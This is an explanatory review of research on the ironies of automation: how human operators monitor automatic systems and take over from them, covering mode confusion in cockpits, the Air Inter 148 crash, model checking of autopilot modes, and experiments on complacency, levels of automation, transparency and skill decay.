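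The operator has to monitor the automatic system and take over if it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced process operator can bring a plant to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a novice overshoots back and forth. After months of only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like a novice again. If the plant then responds oddly, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was clumsy. Operators also usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

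Knowledge of the plant fades in the same way, and Bainbridge thought people acquire it only by acting on the plant and seeing the result. In 1983, many supervisors of automatic plants had once run them by hand. There was some concern that the new plants depended on those skills, which the next generation of operators would not have.

An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing now. People who control a process by hand gradually build up a memory of their recent predictions and decisions about it. Some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a supervisor who responds to a sudden alarm has had no such preparation.

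Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's vigilance experiments that nobody can watch effectively for unlikely faults for more than about half an hour, so an alarm system has to do it. Somebody must then notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators write down readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge called this kind of watching "impossible", which is too strong, since Mackworth's results showed a decline in accuracy and not a collapse. But even a moderate decline is serious in a safeguard that is supposed to catch what everything else has missed.

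Her last premise concerns the computer's decisions. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company bought it because human judgement was not good enough, it is also unclear whose judgement should prevail when the two disagree. This premise is probably the least general of the four, since checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, a person who cannot work out the shortest delivery route through fifty towns can still see that the computer's route leaves one out.

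Bainbridge concluded that automation gives the operator a task that only someone already in control could do. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She ran no new experiment and relied on other people's studies and her knowledge of industry, so she could explain why these effects should occur but not how large they are. Later experimenters measured some of them.

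### Failing obviously, and failing too fast

One of Bainbridge's remedies was that "automatic systems should fail obviously". A good controller tends to hide a fault by correcting for it. Suppose a controller holds a tank at 200 litres with a pump that can add up to 10 litres a minute. If the tank starts to leak 4 litres a minute, the controller runs the pump at 4 and the level stays at 200. The leak can grow to 10 litres a minute without changing the level. At 12, the pump is at its limit and the level falls by 2 litres a minute. An operator watching only the level gets no warning before then, although a display of the pump's flow would have shown the leak from the start. Bainbridge wanted the automatic system itself to monitor for such unusual changes.

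She also suggested that displays show the target value next to the actual one. If operators had to monitor a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even if that is less efficient. She advised against making the computer fail more often to keep people alert, since they would stop trusting it.

To preserve skill, operators could control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. Where that is not feasible, they need practice on a simulator. But no simulator can reproduce an unforeseen fault, so for extreme situations trainers should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Written procedures can't cover unforeseen faults either, and designers expect operators to fill the gap. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

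What to do about a failure depends on how long the operator has:

- If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically.
- If the process can wait several minutes while someone works out what is happening, a person can shut it down.
- If there is less time, operators can gain some with responses that they have practised until they are automatic. Where these involve too many steps for the time available, a machine should carry out some of them.
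- If the failure takes only a few seconds and gives no warning, the response must be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs. If nobody can build such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

The final rule limits what a designer can claim for the operator as a last line of defence, because a person cannot guard against a failure that is over before anyone could understand it. Even at Beznau, the crew took about three minutes to find the open valve, though they apparently had a good indicator.

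### Human variability

In *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024), the safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker applied Bainbridge's idea of an irony to human factors, the discipline that studies how people and equipment work together. They argue that the discipline treats the operator as a component that varies too much and tries to reduce the variation through training, procedures, design and automation. Yet these remedies work only because people vary what they do. Designers plan for the work as they imagine it, but the real work always turns out differently, and people adjust what they do to fit.

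In one of their examples, a hospital introduced a new computer system for monitoring patients during heart surgery. Its screens did not suit the staff, who had to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The staff devised an elaborate routine of plugging in cables, labelling channels and zeroing sensors, which produced a screen they could use. They came to call it the "normal" screen, although they had to set it up again before every operation. Enforcing the system's default settings would have made the operations less safe.

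Bainbridge would probably have agreed with much of this, because she thought people became more important as automation advanced and did not believe procedures could cover everything. Davis-Besse is a good example for all three writers, because its crew followed their training for twenty minutes and saved the reactor after the shift supervisor saw that it did not fit the situation.

Bainbridge differs from Hollnagel and Dekker mainly over when people can be relied on to adapt. For Bainbridge, this depends on whether they have enough time, have practised recently and know the current state of the system. Where these are lacking, she would give the task to a machine or not build the system. Hollnagel and Dekker regard adaptation as part of all work and do not say when people can no longer do it. The hospital staff had ample time to work out their routine before the operation, and nobody can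 improvise like that in two seconds. Hollnagel and Dekker accept that variation should stay within "acceptable limits", but the only way they offer to set those limits is to study how people actually work.

Their argument is stronger for slower failures that the designer has misunderstood, where a strict rule may prevent the operator from doing the right thing. They cite research in which breaking the rules was safer than following them, but to know how often this happens, one would also need to count the cases in which breaking them did harm.

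### What a mode is

During the 1980s, airlines began to buy aircraft with "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replaced many of the separate dials. A flight management system could now fly a whole route that the pilots had typed in. Pilots could also use a panel below the windscreen to give the autopilot one target at a time, such as a heading or an altitude.

These systems have many modes. A mode is a setting that determines how an automatic system responds to a given input. Caps Lock, for instance, switches a keyboard between two modes, so the same key types "a" in one and "A" in the other. Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes the system is in one mode but it is in another. This happens when someone types a password without realising that Caps Lock is on, and they are unlikely to notice because the screen shows only dots.

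Modes are harder to track in an aircraft than on a keyboard. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, counted at least five ways one airliner's automation could change altitude. Different parts of the system had their own modes, shown on different displays. Modes could also change without anyone touching a control, for example when the aircraft reached a target altitude or was about to fly at an unsafe speed. A pilot could therefore select the right mode, look away, and later be wrong about which mode was active.

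Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University used the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore as an example. The aircraft had entered a mode called "open descent", in which the engines idle and the autopilot ignores any altitude limits programmed for the route. Pilots could enter this mode in three ways. Two involved pulling a knob, and the third was selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off within 200 feet of its previous target. At any other time, selecting a lower altitude would not have changed the mode. Sarter and Woods inferred that the pilot did not know the aircraft was so close to its target, and so had no reason to expect or look for a mode change. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines idling.

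### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods had already collected pilots' stories of being surprised by the automation and watched crews learning to fly glass cockpits. They then tested twenty airline pilots one at a time on a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown glass cockpits for about 1,000 hours on average, and the other six were finishing their training. Each flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in about an hour. An instructor acted as both the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer introduced faults and took notes. During quiet periods, the pilots answered questions about what the automation was doing and would do next.

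Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the ordinary tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern, but more than fourteen made mistakes on seven less common tasks and questions.

| Situation | What the pilot needed to know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a take-off at 40 knots | Below 64 knots the automatic throttles will push the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects them | 4 of 20 disconnected them without prompting |
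| Watching the mode display during take-off | Which two main indications should appear | 5 of 20 named both |
| Preparing to abandon a landing | The go-around mode becomes available below 2,000 feet | 5 of 20 knew the height |
| Leaving the automatic approach mode to avoid another aircraft | Three actions that work, and several plausible ones that do not | 3 of 20 knew all three, and 7 knew none |

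One of the four who disconnected the throttles did so only because he thought it was standard procedure. In another test, the observer removed the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and its indications disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. As with the burnt-out lamp described earlier, they had to detect that something was missing.

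Experience helped pilots avoid some errors. Five of the six trainees at least once typed in a new target and forgot to activate the mode that would act on it, while only two of the fourteen experienced pilots did. But experience had not taught the pilots what happens in rare situations. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Ordinary flights seldom reveal such gaps, and pilots can avoid difficult modes by using those they know well.

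The study was small, and the pilots were volunteers flying one type of aircraft. Some results record only what pilots said they would do, and a pilot who forgets to mention the throttles might still feel the levers move under his hand during a real take-off and hold them back. Sarter and Woods blamed both the displays and gaps in the pilots' mental models, but they did not compare different displays or kinds of training, so the results cannot show how much each contributed. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since most pilots got the same things wrong.

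Sarter and Woods suggested fewer and simpler modes, training pilots to use their knowledge in unusual situations, and making mode changes easier to notice, perhaps with sounds. Some pilots in the study could recite facts about the automation but did not apply them in flight, so longer manuals would probably not have helped much. After a study of complete simulated flights, Sarter and Woods (2000) again argued in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* that poor mode awareness is more than a pilot problem.

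### Air Inter 148

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg hit a mountain in the dark, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) gives the sequence of events, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Airbus A320-111* describes the cockpit in more detail.

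The controller warned the crew that the approach they had planned would mean a delay, so they accepted another. The new approach relied on a radio beacon that gave direction and distance but no guidance on height, so the pilots had to set the descent themselves. The captain noted that the descent angle should be 3.3 degrees. The aircraft left 5,000 feet at about the right place, 11 nautical miles from the beacon, but descended at 3,300 feet a minute.

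The autopilot panel showed both kinds of target in the same window. In flight-path-angle mode, the autopilot held an angle in degrees, and a 3.3-degree descent appeared as "-3.3". In vertical-speed mode, it held a rate in feet per minute, and the window left off the last two zeros, so a descent of 3,300 feet a minute appeared as "-33". Pilots pressed a button to change modes and turned the same button to set the number.

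The difference was large. At about 145 knots, an aircraft covers roughly 14,700 feet over the ground each minute, so at 3.3 degrees it descends at

14,700 × tan 3.3° ≈ 850 feet per minute

A descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute is nearly four times as steep, at an angle of almost 13 degrees. The aircraft lost 2,380 feet before hitting the mountain at 2,620 feet. At that rate the descent would take 43 seconds, which fits its actual duration of about 45 seconds. RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, a summary by a German research group, gives 4,300 feet as the normal height at that point, so the aircraft was about 1,700 feet too low.

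Investigators did not prove that the captain had used the wrong mode, but they considered it quite probable that the crew had either mixed up the modes, by forgetting to switch or not switching properly, or set the wrong value. They thought a control panel fault, such as a failed mode button or a corrupted number, was very improbable. The matching digits are good evidence that a number meant for one mode was entered in the other. But it is unclear from them whether the captain forgot to press the button or pressed it without effect, since the window would have shown "-33" in both cases.

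A label near the number and the main flight display in front of each pilot showed which mode was active, but Sarter and Woods pointed out that this was easy to miss. A vertical speed of "two thousand five hundred feet" and an angle of "two point five degrees" sound different when spoken, but they looked almost the same in the window. A pilot checking for two threes would have seen them in either mode. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* reproduces the commission's opinion that the design of these controls could have contributed to the accident. Later versions of the display showed all four digits, "-3300".

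Other safeguards were weak at Strasbourg that night. The captain had 8,806 flying hours, but only 162 in an A320. The two pilots had never flown together before and communicated badly. They left out several required call-outs, and both concentrated on lining up with the runway, so neither watched the descent closely. About 30 seconds into the descent, the captain remarked that they needed to watch it, but this was too late. The aircraft was only 1,000 feet above the ground and, at that rate, had about 18 seconds left. He had caught a similar problem in time seven weeks earlier, when he noticed another A320 descending unexpectedly fast, at 5,000 feet a minute, and overrode the autopilot.

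The aircraft also had no ground-proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is about to hit the ground and might have warned the crew in time. France had not made the system compulsory, and Air Inter had decided against it out of concern about false alarms, which had been common in French tests in the 1970s. In the United States, an average of 2.8 airliners a year had flown into the ground under control in the five years before the system became compulsory. The figure then fell to between zero and two a year. By 1992, Air Inter had begun to buy an improved version for its A320s but had not yet installed any.

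### Comparing the machine with the mental model

Some researchers tried to find sources of mode confusion by analysing the design, without waiting for an accident. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed one method, and Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, used a closely related one. The analyst draws one state diagram of the machine, showing the conditions it can be in and the events that move it between them, and a second of the operator's mental model. A computer then runs both through the same events and searches for a point where they don't match.

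John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, took his example from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators of the DC-9 and MD-88. One captain had permission to climb from 2,100 feet to 5,000 and stay there. He set 5,000 feet as the limit and began to climb. Near that height, the autopilot entered a "capture" mode to level off gently. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet and levelled off at about 5,500, after he had noticed and intervened. "Oops, it didn't arm," he said. The limit had been armed, but entering the capture mode had cancelled it.

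A simplified version of this autopilot has three modes, called climb, capture and hold. Each row of the table shows a state the autopilot can be in, and the columns show its next state after each event.

| State now | Pilot sets the limit | Aircraft nears 5,000 ft | Pilot adjusts the climb rate | Aircraft reaches 5,000 ft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb, limit off | Climb, limit on | No change | No change | No change |
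| Climb, limit on | No change | Capture, limit off | No change | Hold, limit off |
| Capture, limit off | No change | No change | Climb, limit off | Hold, limit off |
| Hold, limit off | No change | No change | Climb, limit off | No change |

The pilot's mental model leaves out the capture mode. In this model, once the limit is on, it stays on until the aircraft reaches 5,000 feet and levels off, however fast the aircraft climbs. The model therefore has three states: climbing without a limit, climbing with a limit, and holding. Leaving out the capture mode does no harm if the pilot can still correctly predict whether the aircraft will stop at 5,000 feet.

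| Event | Autopilot's state | Will the aircraft stop? | Pilot's model | Does the pilot expect it to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climb, limit off | No | Climbing without a limit | No |
| Pilot sets the limit | Climb, limit on | Yes | Climbing with a limit | Yes |
| Aircraft nears 5,000 ft | Capture, limit off | Yes | Climbing with a limit | Yes |
| Pilot adjusts the climb rate | Climb, limit off | **No** | Climbing with a limit | **Yes** |

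To be sure of finding such a sequence, the computer starts from the first pair of states and tries all four events. It records each new pair it reaches and repeats this from there until it finds a disagreement or runs out of new pairs. Four machine states and three mental states can form at most 12 pairs, so someone could do this example by hand. Rushby's program found the same sequence in a slightly fuller model in 0.24 seconds. Such programs routinely search tens of millions of states, whereas test pilots can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences.

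An analyst can use the same diagram to test a display by looking for two states that look alike to the pilot but lead to different results. Suppose the cockpit's only indicator is a lamp for the limit. The lamp is dark in both "climb, limit off" and "capture", but at 5,000 feet the aircraft keeps climbing in the first state and levels off in the second. A display that showed only the mode would also fail, because both climb states would look the same. Showing both the mode and the limit distinguishes all four states.

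Rushby also used the method to test a repair that other researchers had proposed, in which the limit stays on until the aircraft is holding its altitude. This solved the original problem but created another: if the pilot chose to hold an altitude partway up, the autopilot cancelled the limit while the pilot's model still included it. Correcting this exposed a third disagreement, over what happens if the pilot presses the limit button again during capture. After he made the autopilot ignore the button at that stage, the program found no further disagreements. Each change took only minutes to test. Rushby did not know how closely his model matched the real MD-88, so these results demonstrate the method rather than faults in that aircraft.

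He then added a pilot who was occasionally forgetful, so the pilot's belief about whether the limit was on could change at any moment. This produced many disagreements between the pilot's belief and the machine, until he added a cockpit light that showed whether the limit was on and had the pilot read it before every action. Rushby suggested that analysts could check an operating manual against its machine in the same way. They could also compare a mental model learned on one aircraft with how another works, to find out what pilots need to learn when they switch.

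### What the diagrams leave out

The analyst has to guess the pilot's mental model, usually from training materials or specialists' advice, and real pilots may believe something else. Hollnagel and Dekker object to this approach in general because it treats the user as a machine with a fixed list of states, while people interpret the same information in endlessly different ways. The objection is less serious if the aim is only to find traps, because one plausible belief that leads to a surprise is reason enough to look at the design again. It matters much more if someone wants to claim that a design is safe, since a search that finds nothing covers only the beliefs the analyst wrote down. The machine's side is likewise limited to what was modelled, as Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2013) note in their review, *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, because the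 mathematical proof is about a scaled model of the system.

Diagrams like these also don't show how much time passes between events. In the table, the captain adjusts the climb rate after the autopilot enters capture mode, as if he could have looked at the display in between. In the simulator, the two events were a tenth of a second apart, too short for anyone to read a display and change their mind. Rushby's light would not have helped him, but an autopilot that kept the limit active would have.

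The diagrams also do not show whether anyone will notice an indication. Rushby acknowledged that his method does not address excessive demands on attention or difficulty recalling the right mental model. The A320's panel would have passed the display test, because "-33" and "-3.3" are different and a label gave the mode. The vanished landing guidance in Sarter and Woods's simulator would also have passed, because the display did change when the signal failed. Researchers have to test people to find out whether they notice such differences in time.

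## Experiments on monitoring and taking over, 1993–2026

Bainbridge's argument did not establish how badly people monitor a machine or take over from it. Around 1980, some psychologists had already compared people's performance with and without automation. From the early 1990s, psychologists also compared different kinds and degrees of automation, mostly by testing students at desktop computers. Some of the effects found in these experiments did not appear when researchers made similar comparisons with professional crews in full-size simulators.

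### Watching a machine that is usually right

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a simple flight simulation with three tasks. Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at the right level. The computer watched four gauges for faults, but it sometimes missed one, and participants had to catch it.

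*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the same set-up with 24 adults. In each ten-minute period, 16 faults pushed a needle away from the middle of its gauge. When the computer detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the needle and press a key. The lights depended on what the computer detected, so they were wrong in exactly the cases where the person had to act.

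Everyone worked through twelve ten-minute blocks. For one group, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults for half of these people and 9 for the other half. For a second group, it alternated between the two rates from one block to the next.

The groups differed reliably in every block except the first. People whose computer varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed. Detection stayed low among those whose computer had constant reliability, which Parasuraman's team called complacency.

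The rarity of the faults does not explain this result, although the signals that Mackworth's observers missed were rare. People whose computer always missed seven faults in ten minutes did no better than those whose computer always missed two. The team proposed that people judge a machine early if it always behaves the same way, and then stop checking whether their judgement was right.

When watching the gauges was their only task, participants caught the faults the computer missed very efficiently, whatever its reliability. So they could see the faults, and they missed them when they had other tasks to do. The researchers had also told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated, while warning them that the automation was not completely reliable. Participants may have neglected the gauges partly because they were following these instructions.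 That can't explain the difference between the groups, though, because both had the same instructions.

Poor monitoring of this kind is hard to see while the computer is working. Suppose the computer catches 14 of 16 faults and the person catches one of the other two. Together they catch 94 per cent. If the computer then stops and the person still catches only half, the total falls to 8 of 16, or 50 per cent. The researchers switched the computer off for the last twenty minutes. People who had worked with the computer whose reliability stayed constant then improved, but never caught up with the others.

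An autopilot is far more reliable than either of these computers, and the team could only suggest that the effect would persist at 99 per cent or above. At least one accident fits that suggestion. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) cites the 1987 Northwest Airlines crash at Detroit, which only one person on board survived. The crew had not set the wing flaps and slats for take-off, and the automatic warning they relied on to tell them of such a mistake failed to sound.

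### Taking over after a failure

The out-of-the-loop effect is the difficulty people have when they must take over a task that a machine has been doing. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested for this effect with a navigation task. Participants worked with an expert system, a program that reproduces a specialist's reasoning, and had different amounts of control over the decisions. Then the system failed and they had to decide for themselves.

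Decisions after the failure took longer when people had lower situation awareness, and both situation awareness and decision time tended to be worse when the expert system had been doing more. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from working on a problem to reviewing the system's answer. This is close to Bainbridge's point that people remember a process through their own decisions about it.

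A short spell of automation does not always have this effect. In another experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, 18 young adults did the joystick, gauge and fuel tasks by hand for ten minutes, handed one task to the computer for ten minutes, and then took it back. They did this four times. After taking over, they did not perform reliably worse than before, or than six people who had no automation. However, they could resume each task from what was on the screen, whereas a control-room operator who takes over often needs to know what happened half an hour earlier.

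Kaber and Endsley compared ten ways of dividing a task between person and computer. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen before the boxes reached it. There were always too many, so the task involved planning which to deal with, choosing a plan and carrying it out. The ten arrangements gave these jobs to the student, the computer or both. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation failed three times and left the student in control for a minute.

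When the computer stopped, students recovered more slowly and dealt with fewer boxes if they had been working under arrangements in which they lined up targets for it in advance. Kaber and Endsley thought these students were paying attention to future boxes and so were slow to notice that the computer had stopped. In one of these arrangements the student had made all the choices, so making the decisions did not by itself keep people ready to take over.

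In the other trials, the researchers froze the screen at random moments and asked the students about the boxes. They understood the situation better when the computer chose the plan, or helped to choose it, than when they chose alone. This looks like the opposite of what Endsley and Kiris found. Students who had to plan, choose and monitor were probably too busy to look at all the boxes. People can apparently lose track when a machine leaves them too little to do or when they have too much to do, so a designer who gives work back to the operator to solve the first problem may cause the second.

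### Levels and stages of automation

Researchers needed a way to compare how automated such arrangements were. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had proposed a scale of ten levels in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Its best-known later wording is roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
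| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person |

The important step for an operator is between levels 5 and 6. If the operator is distracted, the machine does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

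In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens pointed out that a machine can automate different parts of a job to different levels. They separated four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A satnav gathers traffic reports, works out the delays and chooses a route, but the driver still steers. A simpler one might show the traffic jams and leave the choice of route to the driver as well.

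Regulators have adopted such scales. In 2021, the International Maritime Organization adopted four levels for ships, from decision support for a crew on board to full autonomy (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025, *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*).

Airlines have found levels of automation less useful. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a US government working group's account of several airlines that had written fixed levels into their policies for pilots. The airlines gave them up because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttles and flight management system on and off separately, so it is often impossible to say which of two combinations is the higher level. An experimenter can avoid this problem by comparing only arrangements where one clearly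 automates more than the other, but a pilot has to use whatever combination suits the flight.

### The lumberjack effect

By 2014 there were enough experiments for a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. It covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Its main result was that more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens performance when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

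Few of the experiments had reported how large their effects were, so the researchers used ranks. For each experiment, they took every pair of conditions and noted whether the more automated one had the higher or lower result. With three degrees of automation there are three pairs, and if two go up and one goes down, the rank correlation is

(2 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.33

A correlation of +1 means that the result rose with every increase in automation, and −1 that it fell every time. Differences too small to be statistically significant counted as ties, for which the formula has a correction. These are the averages:

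| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in routine work is the best supported of these. With more automation, workload fell in six experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. Situation awareness fell in five experiments and rose in two. Endsley and Kiris's study had one of the larger effects, a correlation of −0.84 both for awareness and for performance after the failure.

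The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments that compared machines that only gathered or analysed information with machines that also chose the action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. A plausible reason is that people who still choose the action have to keep up with the situation. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the meta-analysis team ran both, so the −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks.

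Ranks also show only the direction of an effect, and a designer needs to know its size. Suppose that extra automation saves one minute on every task except the one in 1,000 when it breaks down. It saves time overall if each breakdown adds less than 999 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. This would almost certainly be the case in an office. In an aircraft, where a breakdown can kill people, the time saved might never justify the risk. The meta-analysis gives a reason to expect some additional loss from breakdowns, but no way to estimate how much.

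### Nuclear crews

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubted that any of this applied to professionals at work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they studied licensed nuclear crews in a simulator of a whole plant. The crews tested a pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three versions of a computerised procedure that did progressively more of the work. They had to deal with a valve that did not close, as at Three Mile Island.

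The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, but their workload and handling of the failure did not change measurably. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the model. Their best objection is that the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation breaks down or gives bad advice, whereas in this experiment the procedure system worked throughout and a valve in the plant failed. A more capable procedure system might well help with a stuck valve. This is a fair answer to the claim that the model is wrong. The experiment is still informative, because dealing with plant faults is a large part of an operator's job, and extra automation did not make crews noticeably worse at handling one.

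They also objected to the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew which plant readings were important at that moment. Somebody can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. The experiment did not measure this second kind of knowledge, which the crew at Three Mile Island needed.

With only eight crews in each condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on workload or on handling the failure. The small sample is a weaker explanation for the rise in awareness, although that rise was borderline (*p* = 0.05), according to Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. The same slides show that operators reported more trouble keeping up with the procedure as automation increased, which favours the other side. Jamieson and Skraaning gave this less weight than the measured performance. They may be right,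 but whether operators feel they have lost track is relevant to whether they will step in.

The slides describe three other simulator studies:

- In 2002 the French utility EDF tested automated procedures. Routine work became more efficient, and nothing changed in handling failures, awareness or workload. But most participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and they worked alone instead of in crews.
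- In 2009 crews supervised automation that took a plant from a cold start to half power. Researchers searched the results for signs that operators had lost track and found 17 probable cases, against 127 where they had kept up. After plant experts had examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline was absent.
- In a study from 1998, plant experts had sorted six scenarios into high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the sorting by counting what the automatic devices did and for how long. Depending on the formula, almost any scenario could come out as highly automated.

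In contrast to other work in the same industry, Tao (2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures improved operators' performance and reduced their workload but also lowered their situation awareness, as the lumberjack model predicts. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how far the effect extends to complex workplaces, which seems right.

### Showing more of what the automation does

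If operators lose track of a machine, an obvious remedy is transparency, which means showing them what it is doing, why, and what it is likely to do next. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments that tested this, again with licensed crews in a full nuclear simulator.

Two of the experiments studied the many small automatic devices in a plant, such as controllers that hold a temperature steady and interlocks that block an unsafe action. Crews performed better when displays showed what these devices were doing. In the third experiment, a larger program carried out whole procedures, and its own displays of what it was doing did not improve the crews' performance.

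The difference may be in what the operator has to do with the information. A mark beside a valve shows that an interlock is holding it shut, and the operator is already looking there. With a separate account of a program's progress, the operator has to read it and then work out what it means for the plant. The experiments did not test this explanation, and the third one differed from the others in several ways.

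Military researchers have studied displays for more independent machines, such as robots and programs that recommend a plan. The US Air Force and Army have used a model with three levels of transparency, in which a display shows the machine's goals, then adds its reasons, then adds the outcome it predicts. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, went through the tests of this model:

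| Measure | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|
| Task performance | Sometimes better, but not steadily so from one level to the next |
| Workload | Mostly no reliable change |
| Trust | Sometimes clearly higher, sometimes only in part of an experiment |
| Situation awareness | Small gains in one study, none in another, and no reported result in three more |

The table only weakly supports the idea that more information gives people a better mental model. Only two of the studies reported on awareness, which is probably the measure closest to a mental model. Higher trust is ambiguous, since trust should go up when the machine is right and down when it is wrong. Performance may have improved only because a display drew attention to a fault, without the person understanding the machine any better.

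Skraaning and colleagues also found that designers had interpreted the three levels differently, sometimes putting the same information at different levels, so a null result may reflect a poor display. They are critics of the model and may have judged the evidence strictly. With other transparent displays, people have often become better at judging when to accept a machine's advice, without taking longer or reporting more workload. It is safest to conclude that some information helps some operators with particular decisions, but that adding more is not a dependable way to keep them informed.

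### Measured loss of skill

Most of these experiments lasted a few hours, too short to show the loss of skill that Bainbridge warned about. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* and lists skill decay among the lasting effects of automation on people. To measure skill decay, researchers need to observe the same kind of work before and after people have used automation for some time.

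Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish medical centres introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. After its introduction, doctors used it for some patients but not others.

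Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true drop could be quite small.

The patients in the two periods were different people, however, and there was no comparison group of doctors who had never used AI, so something else that changed at the centres that winter could have lowered the rate. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have searched less actively because they were used to seeing a box drawn round each growth. In that case they might recover within days, while a real loss of skill would take longer to repair. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to follow the doctors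 after permanently removing the AI.

The result is still worrying for a last line of defence, because a missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient if the cause was habit. It also came from experienced doctors treating real patients, so it is more relevant to working operators than most of the laboratory evidence.

### From students to working operators

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis. Only one of the other four measured how people coped after the automation broke down. It tested air traffic controllers and found no effect of the degree of automation. The evidence that more automation makes breakdowns harder to handle therefore comes almost entirely from students who had learned the task a few hours earlier. Professionals might do better because they know the system well, or worse because years of working with reliable automation have taught them not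 to expect a failure.

The benefit to routine performance has appeared with airline pilots and in the EDF simulator as well as with students, though not in every study. In one experiment in the meta-analysis, military personnel planning routes for drones performed worse with more automation. Balfe tested expert operators on a realistic simulation with three levels of automation in *Impact of Automation*, and confirmed some of the laboratory results. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report mixed findings from research on workload and on how often drivers look away from the road in partly automated cars.

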